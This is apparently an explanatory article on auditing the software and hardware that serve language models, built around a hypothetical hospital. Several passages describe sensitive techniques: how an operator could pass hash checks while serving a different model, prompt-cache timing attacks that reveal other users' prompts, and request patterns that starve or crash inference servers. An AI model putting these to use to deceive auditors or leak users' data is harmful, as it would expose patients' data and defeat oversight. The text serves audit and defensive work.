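# Auditing the Infrastructure That Serves AI Models

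## The serving stack and what an audit of it has to show

A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. To produce text, it needs software that loads the weights onto processors and uses them to process a user's words. The serving stack is all the software, firmware and hardware between a user's request and the model's answer. For a model offered over the internet, it includes programs that receive and distribute requests, a program that runs the model, an operating system, device drivers, and firmware (the low-level software inside a chip, which the manufacturer usually supplies and signs). Auditing the stack means checking whether it does what the company that runs it claims. Testing the model alone cannot show this, because the stack could send users' requests to a different model.

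The numbers from here on come from an invented case. A hospital summarises patient notes with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. A hosting firm serves the model on a machine with eight GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic), rented from a cloud company. The hospital sends 1,000,000 requests a day, and each answer is 500 output tokens long, a token being a word or a piece of one. That is 500 million output tokens a day, or an average of about 12 requests and 5,800 output tokens a second. The volume is high for one hospital, but round numbers keep the arithmetic easy.

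### One request, from the ward to the chip and back

When a doctor asks for a summary of a patient's notes, the hospital's software encrypts the request and sends it to the hosting firm's gateway, the program that accepts outside traffic and passes each request to a machine that can answer it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes two ways of handling the encrypted request. In one, the service provider decrypts it and forwards it to the model. In the other, only a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area inside the machine that runs the model, can decrypt it. The hospital's contract uses the first, simpler arrangement, so the hosting firm's software handles the notes in readable form.

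Many firms manage their machines with Kubernetes, an orchestrator, which is software that starts, places, updates and stops programs across many machines. According to Kubernetes' *Introduction* to its inference gateway, the gateway selects a pool of servers and passes the request's details to a component called the endpoint picker. The picker collects load figures from the servers and chooses a server, and the gateway forwards the request there. The same gateway can split traffic between two versions of a model. According to Kubernetes' *Introducing Gateway API Inference Extension* (2025), the exchange still looks like one normal request to the client, despite the extra step. The hosting firm could send every tenth request to another model, or to a second machine that the hospital has never heard of, and the doctor would see no difference on the ward's screen.

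The orchestrator started the programs before the doctor's request arrived and takes no part in processing it. It can replace those programs at any time, so whoever controls it can change the software between two requests.

On the chosen machine, the request reaches the inference server, the program that loads the model, groups requests and computes the answers. vLLM, a common open-source inference server, can run as many separate processes. Its *Architecture Overview* counts 17 on an eight-GPU machine that runs four copies of a model, each split across two GPUs. Four API servers take in requests, four engine cores schedule them, eight workers drive one GPU each, and a coordinator balances the load. Suppose the hosting firm uses this arrangement.

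Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through the code as of August 2025. An API server turns the text into tokens and attaches a request ID, a timestamp and the settings for the answer. It then picks the engine with the lowest score, calculated as four times the number of waiting requests plus the number running. For example, it picks an engine with none waiting and 27 running, which scores 27, over one with 2 waiting and 20 running, which scores 28. Which pair of GPUs processes the patient's notes therefore depends on the load at that instant. The workers send the computation through the GPU driver, the part of the operating system that passes commands to the device, and firmware inside the GPU manages how the chip carries them out. Tokens come back one at a time. The server turns them into text, adds details such as why the answer stopped, and returns the response through the gateway.

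vLLM runs on top of programs that started before it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) lists them in order: a small program fixed in the processor's read-only memory, firmware, a bootloader that finds the operating system, the kernel at the operating system's core, a hypervisor on virtualised machines, and last the application, which has the fewest privileges. The hypervisor divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. In a standard set-up it manages their memory and so can read it, including any patient notes.

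### Batching, the KV cache and the logs

To produce one token, a GPU has to read all the weights it holds, and up to a point, doing this for ten requests takes about as long as doing it for one. vLLM therefore computes the next token for a batch of requests at each step, and new requests can join between steps. If an answer takes ten seconds, the hospital has about 116 requests in progress at any moment, or 29 on each engine. Gordic describes how the software joins a batch into one long sequence and uses position numbers and masks so that each request draws only on its own text.

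The server also keeps a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier text so the server doesn't have to recompute them. vLLM divides this cache into blocks of 16 tokens, so a 500-token answer takes up 32 blocks. If two prompts begin with the same text, such as standing instructions the hospital puts at the top of every request, vLLM by default computes that part once and uses the stored blocks for both.

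Two patients' requests can thus share a GPU, a pass through the model and some stored results. The bookkeeping that separates them can fail silently. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in which one request's answer picked up stored state from another request, with no error message.

Nearly every component on this path can write log entries. The gateway can record that a request arrived and where it went, and the orchestrator can record which program it started or replaced. The API server can log the request ID, the time and the token count, and the host can log the launch of each virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists, for a deployment with hardware-protected memory, the signal that each connection between components should give the operator. For general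 monitoring, it specifies an error class, a request ID, a policy version and a component ID, and it excludes prompts, responses, keys and model data. The exclusion protects patients, but it means an auditor can use such a log to establish that a request took place, but not what the model answered. If the gateway diverts a request elsewhere, the API server also has no entry for it. To notice the diversion, an auditor has to compare the gateway's log with the server's, and in the hospital's case the hosting firm administers both.

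### Who can see and change what

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties: the model owner, the data owner and the service provider. *Security Model*, which describes an encrypted service sold by the AI company Cohere, divides the provider's side further, because the firm that operates a service often doesn't own the machines. The hospital's case involves six parties.

| Party | In the example | Can see | Can change |
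|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Published the weights | None of the hospital's traffic | Future releases of the model |
| Operator | The hosting firm | Every request and answer, and its own logs | Model, software, settings, routing, logs |
| Cloud host | Rents out the machine | The machine's memory, through the hypervisor, unless hardware encrypts it | Hypervisor, network, whether the machine runs at all |
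| Hardware vendor | Makers of the CPU and the GPUs | Nothing in normal running | Firmware, through signed updates |
| User | The hospital and its staff | Their own requests and answers | Their own requests |
| Auditor | A specialist whom the hospital hires | Whatever the others open up, and whatever outside tests reveal | Ideally nothing |

If the model were closed, the developer's row would be different, because the developer would have secret weights on somebody else's machine and would want protection from the operator and the cloud host as much as the hospital does.

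A hosting firm may promise that its staff cannot log in to the machine that holds the notes, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that this covers only the data plane, the machines that process the data. Someone with access to the control plane, a set of administration interfaces, can still shut those machines down, duplicate them or rewrite their security policies. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for serving models without exposing prompts to the operator, lists the hypervisor, the host's kernel, the telemetry pipeline and the administrative interfaces as standing between prompt and model, and argues that any one of them is enough to compromise the user's data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore have each party treat all the others as possible attackers. This is a practical way to find out whom each promise depends on, though it may look excessive to a hospital on good terms with its supplier.

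### The four claims

Whatever else the hosting firm's contract contains, an audit of the serving stack tests four claims.

- The software claim: the programs on the machine are the ones the operator states, in the stated versions and with the stated settings.
- The separation claim: users cannot read or disturb one another's requests, and components cannot reach data they have no need of.
- The record claim: the log has an entry for every event it should cover, and nobody has altered or removed one.
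- The model claim: the answers come from the stated model.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. The program that Pattern Labs and Anthropic would place inside the protected area is a general loader that works with many models, so evidence that the right program is running doesn't establish which weights it has loaded. The software claim can be true because a machine runs exactly the stated version of vLLM, but the separation claim is still false if that version contains one of the faults that Zhao and colleagues describe. The record claim raises a separate problem because records may be missing. Gloria Z, writing about the verification of international AI agreements, distinguishes the accuracy of a company's declarations from their completeness, and notes that a hypervisor could start a second, unmonitored virtual machine next to the one that an auditor has verified.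 The hospital would then have an incomplete record even if every entry in the verified machine's log were correct.

### How much each kind of evidence is worth

Financial auditing standards already rank some kinds of evidence. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard from the board that oversees the auditors of listed US companies, rates evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly, and gives a company's own information more weight when the company has effective controls over it. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 15* rates evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company above evidence from internal sources alone. For the serving stack, these rules suggest ranking evidence, from weakest to strongest, as the operator's word, documents, source review, live tests and cryptographic proof.

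The operator's word might be an email from the hosting firm that names the model and the version of vLLM. Documents (configuration files, diagrams, exported logs) are more specific, and an auditor can check them against one another, but they still come from the firm. In a source review, the auditor reads the code and learns what a program built from it would do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress that the compiled program may not match the source, and if one party alone controls the build, the others have no assurance that it does. Live tests partly address this problem because the auditor sends requests to the running service and observes the results. However, they cover only those requests, and an operator that recognises test traffic can treat it better than the rest. A cryptographic proof lets the auditor check a statement by calculation, and if the proof's assumptions hold, nobody could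 feasibly produce a valid proof of a false statement.

The order measures how hard it is for an operator to deceive the auditor, not how much the auditor learns. A proof usually covers one narrow fact, and a reviewer who reads the scheduler's code may find a fault that no proof of the software's identity would reveal.

Most of these proofs rest on two tools. One is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same value, changing a single digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same value. If the developer publishes the hash of the weights, the auditor can hash the hosting firm's copy and compare 64 characters instead of many gigabytes. vLLM uses hashes to recognise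 cached text. It includes the previous block's hash when computing each new one, so a match covers everything up to that point. A hash covers only what went into the calculation. Gloria Z warns that a careless scheme, such as one that doesn't fully specify the order of the values, would let two quite different models share a hash even if the hash function itself had no weakness.

A digital signature ties a document to a key. The signer holds a private key and shares a matching public one. The signer computes the signature from the document's hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this document. The check does not establish that the document is true or who holds the key. To identify the holder, the auditor needs a certificate from somebody already trusted. Without one, as Gloria Z remarks of signatures made by hardware,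 the auditor learns only that the hash was signed with some key.

### Three adversaries

How much evidence an audit needs depends on who might be cheating. An outside attacker has no legitimate access and has to break in. A dishonest insider works for the hosting firm or the cloud host and abuses the access that job gives, against the employer's wishes. A dishonest operator is the hosting firm itself, which might serve a smaller model to save on GPUs. Cohere's list of threats includes network attackers and privileged insiders, whether at the cloud provider or at Cohere. Gloria Z associates ordinary commercial services with an operator that wants to cut corners. She distinguishes this operator from a state that evades a treaty and may have leverage over the chip makers. A hospital doesn't need to plan for an adversary that powerful.

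Suppose the hosting firm offers a daily hash of the weights file as evidence for the model claim. Every morning a program on the machine computes the hash, a separate server signs it with the firm's private key, and the hospital compares it with the hash the developer published.

This works well against an outside attacker who has replaced the weights file. The hash no longer matches, the attacker has no key to sign a false report, and the hospital finds out by the next morning. Whether it works against an insider depends on how the firm divides duties. An administrator who can edit the reporting program can point it at an untouched copy of the file, and the signing server will sign whatever hash it receives. An outside attacker who gains full administrative rights is then in the same position as an insider.

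The evidence fails if the operator is dishonest. The firm could keep the genuine file on disk, hash it every morning and sign the result, but load a smaller model into the GPUs. Every signature would be valid and every hash would match, even though 500 million tokens a day would come from the wrong model.

The firm in this example both runs the service and vouches for it, and *OpenPcc* requires that no party do both. It uses remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of what the machine has loaded, with keys that trace back to the makers of the CPU and the GPU. The hospital would then depend much less on the hosting firm's word and more on the chip makers'. Cohere, whose service works in a similar way, still lists closed-source firmware from the hardware vendor and the cloud platform among the things customers must trust but cannot inspect.

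## Listing and shrinking the trusted computing base

Before testing anything, an auditor has to establish which parts of the stack a claim depends on, and Cohere's list of what its customers must trust identifies those parts. Security engineers call them the trusted computing base (TCB), which contains every component that could break the claim by failing or giving false information. "Trusted" means only that the claim depends on the component, which may never have been checked.

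### A definition that depends on the claim

John Rushby used the term "trusted computing base" (TCB) in 1981 for an operating system's kernel together with the few processes that may override its access rules. The US Department of Defense then built a grading scheme for computer products around it, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. The National Computer Security Center dates its first issue to August 1983 and its reissue as a Department standard to December 1985. The Orange Book defines the TCB as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms in a system that together enforce a security policy. In 1992, Butler Lampson and colleagues defined it more simply as "a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on", distinct from the much larger amount that can misbehave without harming security.

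The grading scheme did not hold up well, although the term "trusted computing base" outlasted it. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) already described the scheme as an interim stage, and Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) presents its history as a cautionary tale for people who want to mandate better security.

Each definition refers to a policy, or to security in general, so the boundary of the TCB changes with the policy. For example, Tinfoil, a company that serves models from inside protected virtual machines, has a closed-source billing system that runs outside the protected area. According to Tinfoil, the billing system receives token counts, timestamps, the model name and the key that identifies the customer's account, but no prompts or answers. If that is right, a thief who took over the billing system could misuse the hospital's account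 but could not read a patient's notes. The billing system is therefore outside the TCB for the confidentiality of the notes, but inside it for the correctness of the invoice.

Code inside the protected area writes the usage messages sent to the billing system and keeps prompts out of them, so it belongs to the TCB for confidentiality. Tinfoil publishes this code so that customers can see what it sends out.

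### The inventory, worked for the hospital

An auditor starts by writing the claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false. The hospital might choose two:

- Notes: no one outside the hospital can get a patient's notes out of the serving stack.
- Log: the gateway's log has an entry for every request the hospital sent.

The next step is to list the components. An auditor can find most of them by tracing one request from the ward to the chip. Tracing the start-up order, from firmware to application, reveals the layers underneath, and tracing each program back to whoever built and installed it reveals the people, accounts and tools that system diagrams usually omit. NVIDIA's component list is a useful outline for a deployment with hardware-protected memory, but it doesn't include the owner of each part or the status of its source code.

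The auditor then asks whether compromising each component alone could make the claim false. If two components would have to fail together, the auditor records the pair and looks for anything that controls both. An administrator account at the hosting firm controls both the gateway's log and the inference server's log, so the auditor lists the account as a separate component.

The auditor records four facts beside each answer. The version ties the finding to a particular piece of software, and the owner is the party who has to answer questions about it. Whether the source is open determines what kind of evidence the auditor can hope to get. Who can update the component needs the most care, because that party can invalidate the audit's findings the next day.

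In the table, the gateway and the log store run on a second rented machine, and the log holds no prompts or answers.

| Component | Could it alone expose notes? | Could it alone falsify the log? | What identifies the version | Owner | Source | Who can update it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, and the Linux kernel beneath it | Yes | Yes | Hash of the image, kernel release | Hosting firm | Open | Hosting firm |
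| Endpoint picker | Yes, if the gateway passes it the text | No | Hash of the image | Hosting firm | Open | Hosting firm |
| Orchestrator (Kubernetes) | Yes | Yes | Release number and settings | Hosting firm | Open | Hosting firm |
| vLLM and its libraries, including PyTorch | Yes | No | Hash of the image | Hosting firm | Mostly open | Hosting firm |
| Weights file | No, if it holds only numbers | No | Hash of the file | Hosting firm holds a copy | Published weights | Hosting firm |
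| Linux kernel on the GPU machine | Yes | No | Kernel release and settings | Hosting firm | Open | Hosting firm |
| GPU driver | Yes | No | Driver release | NVIDIA | Kernel modules open, the rest closed | Hosting firm installs NVIDIA's releases |
| GPU firmware | Yes | No | Firmware version | NVIDIA | Closed | NVIDIA signs, the machine's administrator installs |
| Hypervisor and CPU firmware | Yes | Yes | Whatever the cloud company discloses | Cloud company and CPU maker | Closed to the hospital | Cloud company |
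| Log store | No | Yes | Release number and settings | Hosting firm | Open | Hosting firm |
| Administrator accounts | Yes | Yes | List of holders and rights | Hosting firm | Not applicable | Hosting firm |

Acting alone, any of nine of the eleven entries could expose a patient's notes, and any of five could falsify the log. Four are in both groups: the gateway, the orchestrator, the hypervisor with the CPU firmware, and the administrator accounts. Those four are a good place to start for an auditor who has a week. The weights file is in neither group, but the claim that the answers come from the stated model depends on it. An inventory for "security" in general would not have shown which claims depend on which entries.

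### What a line count measures

A TCB's size is usually measured in lines of source code. *MicroHasTEE* (2026), a design for running Haskell programs in the protected part of a small chip, gives the standard reason, which is that more code typically means more bugs. More code also takes longer to check. If a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, a program of 10,000 lines takes 50 hours, and one of 10 million lines takes 50,000 hours, or about 28 working years of 1,800 hours each.

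The Linux kernel's source tree holds tens of millions of lines, though any one machine loads only part of them. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that contains only the most basic functions and leaves file systems and most drivers to ordinary programs. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who published a mathematical proof of its correctness in 2009, counted about 8,700 lines of C. Linux is thousands of times larger than seL4, and PyTorch (the library that vLLM uses for its arithmetic), vLLM itself, Kubernetes and NVIDIA's open kernel modules are each many times larger.

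A single line count for any of those projects can mislead, because it depends on the release and on whether it includes comments, tests and support for hardware that the hospital's machine doesn't have. It is better to count the lines in the exact versions listed in the inventory, and to record the date and counting rule with the result.

The counting rule matters even for tiny systems. *safeL4* (2026), which describes an experimental operating system written mostly in a language that prevents many memory errors, reports 22,018 lines for the whole system and 11,688 for its microkernel. The microkernel includes 1,765 "unsafe" lines, for which the compiler doesn't enforce the usual checks. A reader could quote any of these three figures as the size of the trusted part. The paper also counts linked code, the lines that end up in the finished program. By that measure, the language's standard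 libraries make up a large fraction of what the user has to trust. According to the paper, source size and linked size together still do not fully represent the TCB.

A simple line count leaves out dependencies. *MicroHasTEE* reports 4,548 lines for the system's own code and 13,258 for a library it uses. It acknowledges that the compiler, linker, assembler and standard C library also belong to the TCB, but omits them from the table to keep it readable. That is reasonable for a research prototype, but an auditor who left them out would miss a tampered compiler.

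Configuration is harder to count. The Orange Book says that a TCB's strength depends partly on whether parameters are entered correctly, and a serving stack has many parameters. For example, switching off vLLM's sharing of cached text alters the separation between users without changing any code. NVIDIA wants a specification of the image's identity, kernel arguments, attached devices, disks and network devices when a protected virtual machine is launched, and the hospital's auditor should ask for the same.

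The count excludes closed binaries, so a machine can appear to have a smaller TCB because its vendor publishes less. GPU firmware is the largest such gap in the hospital's table, and the audit has to return to it.

The amount of code a reviewer must read also depends on how often it changes. A component of 5,000 lines whose developers rewrite 500 lines a week gives a reviewer 26,000 lines to read in a year, while a stable component of 20,000 lines needs only one reading. Inference servers change often because their developers keep adding models and optimisations. A hosting firm that stops updating its server to keep its audit current also stops receiving fixes.

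The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) concludes that auditing every piece of software is impossible. The group, an industry body that writes standards for hardware-based trust, suggests that vendors undergo one vetted audit that all cloud customers can rely on. That spreads the cost among customers, but it works only for components that many of them run in the same version. The other response is to make the trusted computing base smaller.

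### Four ways to shrink it, and what they cost

The easiest way to shrink the trusted computing base is to use a minimal image. An image is the packaged set of files from which a machine or program starts, and a minimal one leaves out whatever the service can do without. Tinfoil uses a small version of Ubuntu, a common Linux distribution, with a stripped-down kernel. It mounts the system and weight disks read-only and keeps temporary data in memory, so nothing survives a restart except encrypted storage that some customers choose to add. Tinfoil kept Ubuntu because GPU workloads need its wide range of drivers and packages, which suggests that a minimal image for a GPU server can't be very small. Repairs are slower with this approach because every fix needs a new image. A restart also erases anything an investigator might have found in memory, unless it had already been logged to another machine.

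A further step is to remove shell access, the command line through which an administrator can inspect and change a running machine. Without a shell, an insider has no easy way to copy notes from memory. The administrator accounts stay in the hospital's table, however, because the orchestrator can still start a different program. Engineers also lose their usual way of finding out why something broke. NVIDIA's interface requirements make up for part of this loss by requiring specific error messages. The message for a failed launch must identify the missing or unsupported setting, and the message for a connection error must identify the boundary where it occurred without exposing the data. Somebody has to write these messages in advance, so an unforeseen fault will produce an unhelpful one.

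The third way is to move functions, or whole layers, out of the trusted part. A confidential virtual machine (CVM), whose memory the processor encrypts, moves the host out. The Trusted Computing Group explains that the host's operating system and start-up firmware can no longer read or tamper with what runs inside the CVM, and that newer accelerators extend the encrypted path to themselves. The hypervisor would then drop out of the "expose notes" column in the hospital's table. According to the same article, a malicious host may still infer or influence what happens inside through side channels, which are indirect traces such as timing. If this worries the customer, the software that guards against side channels may have to come back into the TCB.

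The move also adds components. NVIDIA's list for such a deployment includes a verifier that checks the hardware's reports, a key broker that releases decryption keys when the check succeeds, and an encrypted store for the model. The key broker matters little to the hospital, whose model is public, but a developer with secret weights could lose the whole model if the broker gave the key to the wrong machine. The move may still be worth making, but judging that requires comparing the complete lists of trusted components before and after it, and the hospital and the developer could reach different conclusions.

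Formal verification reduces doubt about trusted code without removing any of it. Researchers specify exactly what a program should do, then construct a computer-checked proof that the code does it for every possible input. A team at the Australian research institute NICTA produced the first such proof for an operating-system kernel, seL4. Klein and colleagues put the effort at about 20 person-years, part of which went into reusable tools. At the same rate per line, a million lines would take roughly 2,300 person-years. Tools have improved since the 2009 proof, so this is a rough upper estimate, but it explains why people verify kernels and protocols rather than all of PyTorch. The original proof also assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly, and a proof about one version doesn't automatically hold for the next.

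### VECODI and the limits of a 95 percent cut

Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, took the third approach on a microcontroller, a small single-core computer used in sensors and appliances, and measured the result. TrustZone-M, a feature of their chip, divides memory into a Secure World for keys and other sensitive functions and a Normal World for everything else. Protecting a model by running the whole inference program in the Secure World puts 34,865 lines of code there, by their count. Most of those lines are in a library of neural-network routines, and a bug in that library could compromise the keys stored beside it.

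VECODI leaves the inference program in the Normal World and adds four functions, totaling 1,523 lines, to the Secure World. The first sets who may use the model and how often. The second compares the program and the public data with a stored hash, decrypts the private part of the model, and locks the memory so that other Normal World software can't access it. The third turns off interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its current task, then unlocks the memory and runs the program to the end. Nothing else can run during that time, so nothing else can read the model. The third function then locks the memory again and, if asked, signs the result. The fourth erases the private data.

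Kiri and colleagues shrink the trusted code by 95.64 percent, and a run takes 1,161.76 milliseconds, compared with 1,160.93 without protection. This is an impressive result for the claim they set out to protect. However, the total counts only the four functions and omits Trusted Firmware-M, the existing package that they run on and that supplies the cryptography. The neural-network library no longer has to be trusted to protect the keys, but it still computes the answer, so it remains in the TCB for the answer. Kiri and colleagues make the model's provider responsible for writing the inference program correctly, and acknowledge that a vulnerability there would remove the guarantee on the result while leaving the Secure World safe.

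None of this transfers to the hospital's GPU server. VECODI's protection depends on running one inference at a time and stopping everything else for more than a second. The hospital's server has about 116 requests in progress at any moment, and handling one day's requests one at a time, at ten seconds each, would take about 116 days. VECODI's test model also occupies only 76 kilobytes and runs on the processor that does the locking. The hospital's model takes up many gigabytes on eight GPUs, so the notes pass through a driver and through firmware on other chips, which four functions on the CPU cannot freeze.

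### RAND's purpose-built data centre

Instead of trimming a general-purpose server, an operator can start with a purpose-built system. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026 by the American research institute RAND, describes facilities that only run trained models and are designed to protect them from the most advanced state attackers. The design includes as few features as possible at every level, from the overall concept down to the circuits.

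The design divides the system into strict partitions, so that a break-in to one part doesn't open the others. It uses data diodes, which are links whose hardware carries data in one direction only. Formally verified protocols govern what passes between partitions. The design reserves formal methods for the components that need the highest assurance, which limits how much has to be proved. A diode controls the direction of traffic but not its content. An inference service has to send answers out, so an intruder could still try to hide stolen data in them, and the protocol on the outgoing link has to guard against this.

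Comer and Young (2026), a RAND researcher and a consultant, show how to arrive at such a design in their March presentation, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They listed the steps the data centre has to perform, removed every unnecessary step and feature, and only then worked out what each remaining controller must and must not do. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, restricted physical inputs, very few staff on site, and a service that tolerates delay and runs intermittently. They say the usual practice of adding controls to general-purpose machines "has limited upside". *AI Security Priorities* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a single device. Its proposed secure weight module would store the weights and do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant boundary, with no general-purpose software and only a minimal interface to the outside.

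RAND concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments. It also says that proven technologies are enough to build one today. But it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the combination of those technologies is still unproven.

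The hospital would notice the restrictions immediately. Its doctors send about 12 requests a second and expect an answer while the patient is in the room, so the service can't run intermittently. Leaving the software unchanged would allow time for a thorough audit, but it would also delay repairs. If somebody discovered that the inference server could mix up two patients' requests, the fix would have to wait for the next approved rebuild.

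## Testing whether users and components are kept apart

The claim that users and components are kept apart depends on four boundaries: between requests inside one inference server, between tenants on one GPU, between a container and its host, and between the management interface and the network. The claim fails if any one of them does, whether an inference server mixes up two patients' requests or a stranger gets in through a forgotten administration page. A different mechanism enforces each boundary, so an auditor needs a different test for each.

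### Request from request

Inside a vLLM engine, only the program's own bookkeeping separates requests. The operating system runs the engine as a single program, so it cannot keep one patient's KV cache blocks apart from another's. Ordinary tests rarely stress this bookkeeping because they send one request at a time and check the answer.

Zhao and colleagues built GRIEF to test this separation under pressure. GRIEF is a fuzzer, a program that generates many varied inputs and checks for misbehaviour. Instead of altering the bytes of a file or the words of a prompt, as most fuzzers do, it alters a timed trace, which lists when each client sends a request, waits, cancels or disconnects, and how long each prompt is. Every request in a trace is valid. GRIEF shifts the times so that requests overlap differently, adds or removes events, and splices parts of two traces together. It monitors delays,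 memory use and cache activity, keeps the traces that put unusual pressure on the server, and alters those further.

Each request also has a label for its prompt family, and requests in one family contain identical text, so GRIEF can rule out a change in the prompt if an answer changes between two runs. A changed answer still doesn't prove a fault, because GPUs round their results, and the rounding can vary with the batch and change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen.

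To separate rounding from real faults, GRIEF replays the suspect trace with random choice switched off and asks the server for log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each possible token. It finds the first position *p* where the original output *y* and the replayed output *y′* differ, and calculates

Δ = L<sub>p</sub>(y′<sub>p</sub>) − L<sub>p</sub>(y<sub>p</sub>)

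where L<sub>p</sub> is the log-probability in the replay. GRIEF dismisses the case if the original token is among the most likely candidates and Δ is below a set tolerance. Suppose the suspect run gave "63" and the replay gives "87". If the replay assigns them probabilities of 0.48 and 0.50, Δ is about 0.04 and rounding could explain the swap. If it assigns 0.0025 and 0.90, Δ is about 5.9, and something other than rounding probably produced the 63.

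For some serving modes, GRIEF also reads a stream of cache events, which can reveal before any answer changes that the server reused the wrong block. GRIEF reports such an anomaly only if it recurs in at least two thirds of the repeat runs.

Zhao and colleagues ran eight-hour campaigns on vLLM and on SGLang, another widely used open-source inference server. They used a model with only half a billion parameters to keep each trial quick. A small model on a fast GPU leaves the server far from its limits, so overload probably didn't cause the failures. The campaigns don't show how often the same faults would occur with a large model and the hospital's traffic.

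The reported number of faults varies by source. The May 2026 paper claims 15 vulnerabilities, of which developers confirmed 10, including two with CVE numbers (entries in the public catalogue of known security flaws). But its table lists only 13: seven cases of corrupted state, four of performance interference and two crashes. In July, Brachfeld (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, gave 16 vulnerabilities and four CVEs. Later discoveries could explain Brachfeld's higher figures but not the table's lower total. All the counts agree on the ten confirmed faults, so that is the safest number to use.

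#### Contaminated answers

The most worrying class is cross-request contamination, in which one request's stored state affects another request's answer. Zhao and colleagues showed this with school arithmetic problems and an eight-billion-parameter model. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times beside an ordinary request, and ten times beside a request that triggered the fault. In one problem, a mother receives 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. The model answered 87 when the problem ran alone, but in all ten trials beside the trigger it left out the first 24 and answered 63. It explained its reasoning fluently, and the server reported no error.

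The cause of this case is now in dispute. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), the vulnerability's public record as updated in August, notes that the proposed patch did not fix the problem. It also quotes a third party who attributes the problem to rounding, because vLLM groups concurrent requests into batches of different shapes, which can use different GPU routines. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) still listed the dispute on 28 October.

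The experiment doesn't settle whether rounding caused the wrong answer. Answers stayed correct when an ordinary request took the trigger's place, but this counts against rounding only if both requests gave the batch the same shape. Another result fits rounding rather well. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the trigger's text with a repeated string, and then with a long run of digits, the wrong answer stayed exactly the same. If the model had been reading the trigger's cached contents, different contents should have changed the answer. An auditor could repeat the test with vLLM's batch-invariant setting, which keeps the arithmetic the same whatever the batch. If the trigger still changed the answer, rounding would be a poor explanation.

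Developers confirmed all seven faults in the corrupted-state class, so one disputed case doesn't discredit the method. But it is a reason for caution about the strongest claim, Brachfeld's statement that one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. The May paper shows altered answers, and says the disputed case does not behave like a direct leak of text.

#### Starved and crashed servers

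A user can also harm others without touching their data. In one vLLM test, Zhao and colleagues had eight clients send ordinary requests while a ninth repeatedly sent one valid but awkward request, never more than one at a time. The median delay to the first token was 12.1 milliseconds before the interference. During the 47 minutes of interference, only 16 of the ordinary requests received a first token, with a median delay of 18.8 seconds. The paper reports a 1,361-fold increase, but the two medians give about 1,550, so the published figure must come from other values. The service had effectively stopped, though the server was still running and reported no error. Delays returned to normal when the ninth client stopped.

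A trace showed that the delay came from the operating system repeatedly suspending the loop that drives the engine, not from ordinary queueing behind a slow request. Every request depends on that loop, so all of them stalled while the GPU sat idle between steps.

On SGLang, GRIEF took about two minutes to find a combination of valid requests that crashed the server. The server kept answering normally for a while before it failed, so its logs contained little evidence of the cause. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a similar flaw in vLLM that lets one client crash the engine for everybody until it restarts. GitLab's advisory database describes another, in which a stream of short requests fills a shared cache until the machine runs out of memory.

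#### Why users blame the model

People expect language models to make mistakes, so a contaminated answer looks like an ordinary error. In the thread *Qwen3-32B starts hallucinating when CCU increases*, on the forum of Groq, a company that sells access to models, a customer reported testing a model with one to ten simultaneous users. The output was consistent with up to four users, but with more it contained strange tokens, which the customer called hallucinations. A reply attributed them to a problem with prefix caching, which reuses stored results for the start of a prompt, and said the problem was fixed.

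The hospital can copy the customer's test by sending the same requests at low and high load and comparing the answers. An auditor can go further by running a fuzzer on a separate copy of the server with the same version and settings. The fuzzer shouldn't run on the live service, where triggering a fault could stop the ward's work. A clean result doesn't prove that no faults exist, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, because it covers only the traces that the fuzzer tried.

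Checks on live traffic can take weeks to find a rare fault. Suppose a fault spoils one answer in 10,000, which comes to 100 of the hospital's summaries a day, and the auditor mixes in 1,000 requests with known answers every day. The auditor has about a 10 percent chance of hitting the fault on any one day and about a 95 percent chance over 30 days. By then the hospital would have received about 3,000 spoiled summaries.

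### What a shared prompt cache gives away

The cache can leak information even when it works correctly. If the server has already processed the beginning of a prompt, it answers sooner, and anyone who shares the cache can measure the difference. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) timed vLLM with a 2,119-token prefix and found that the first token took 149.6 milliseconds to arrive without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it.

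*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a test that can be run without the operator's help. One account, the "victim", sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account sends a prompt that shares the first 95 percent and records the delay. For comparison, the testers time new random prompts. They collect 250 timings of each kind and use a statistical test, Kolmogorov-Smirnov, to judge whether both sets could come from the same distribution. They report sharing only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. Even the largest version, with 25 victim requests per sample, cost only between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat services.

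In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers. They found caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache among all customers. At least five providers made changes after hearing of the results. However, the timing test can miss a cache. DeepSeek's service reported cache hits in its responses, but the timings showed no significant difference.

#### Guessing a patient's number

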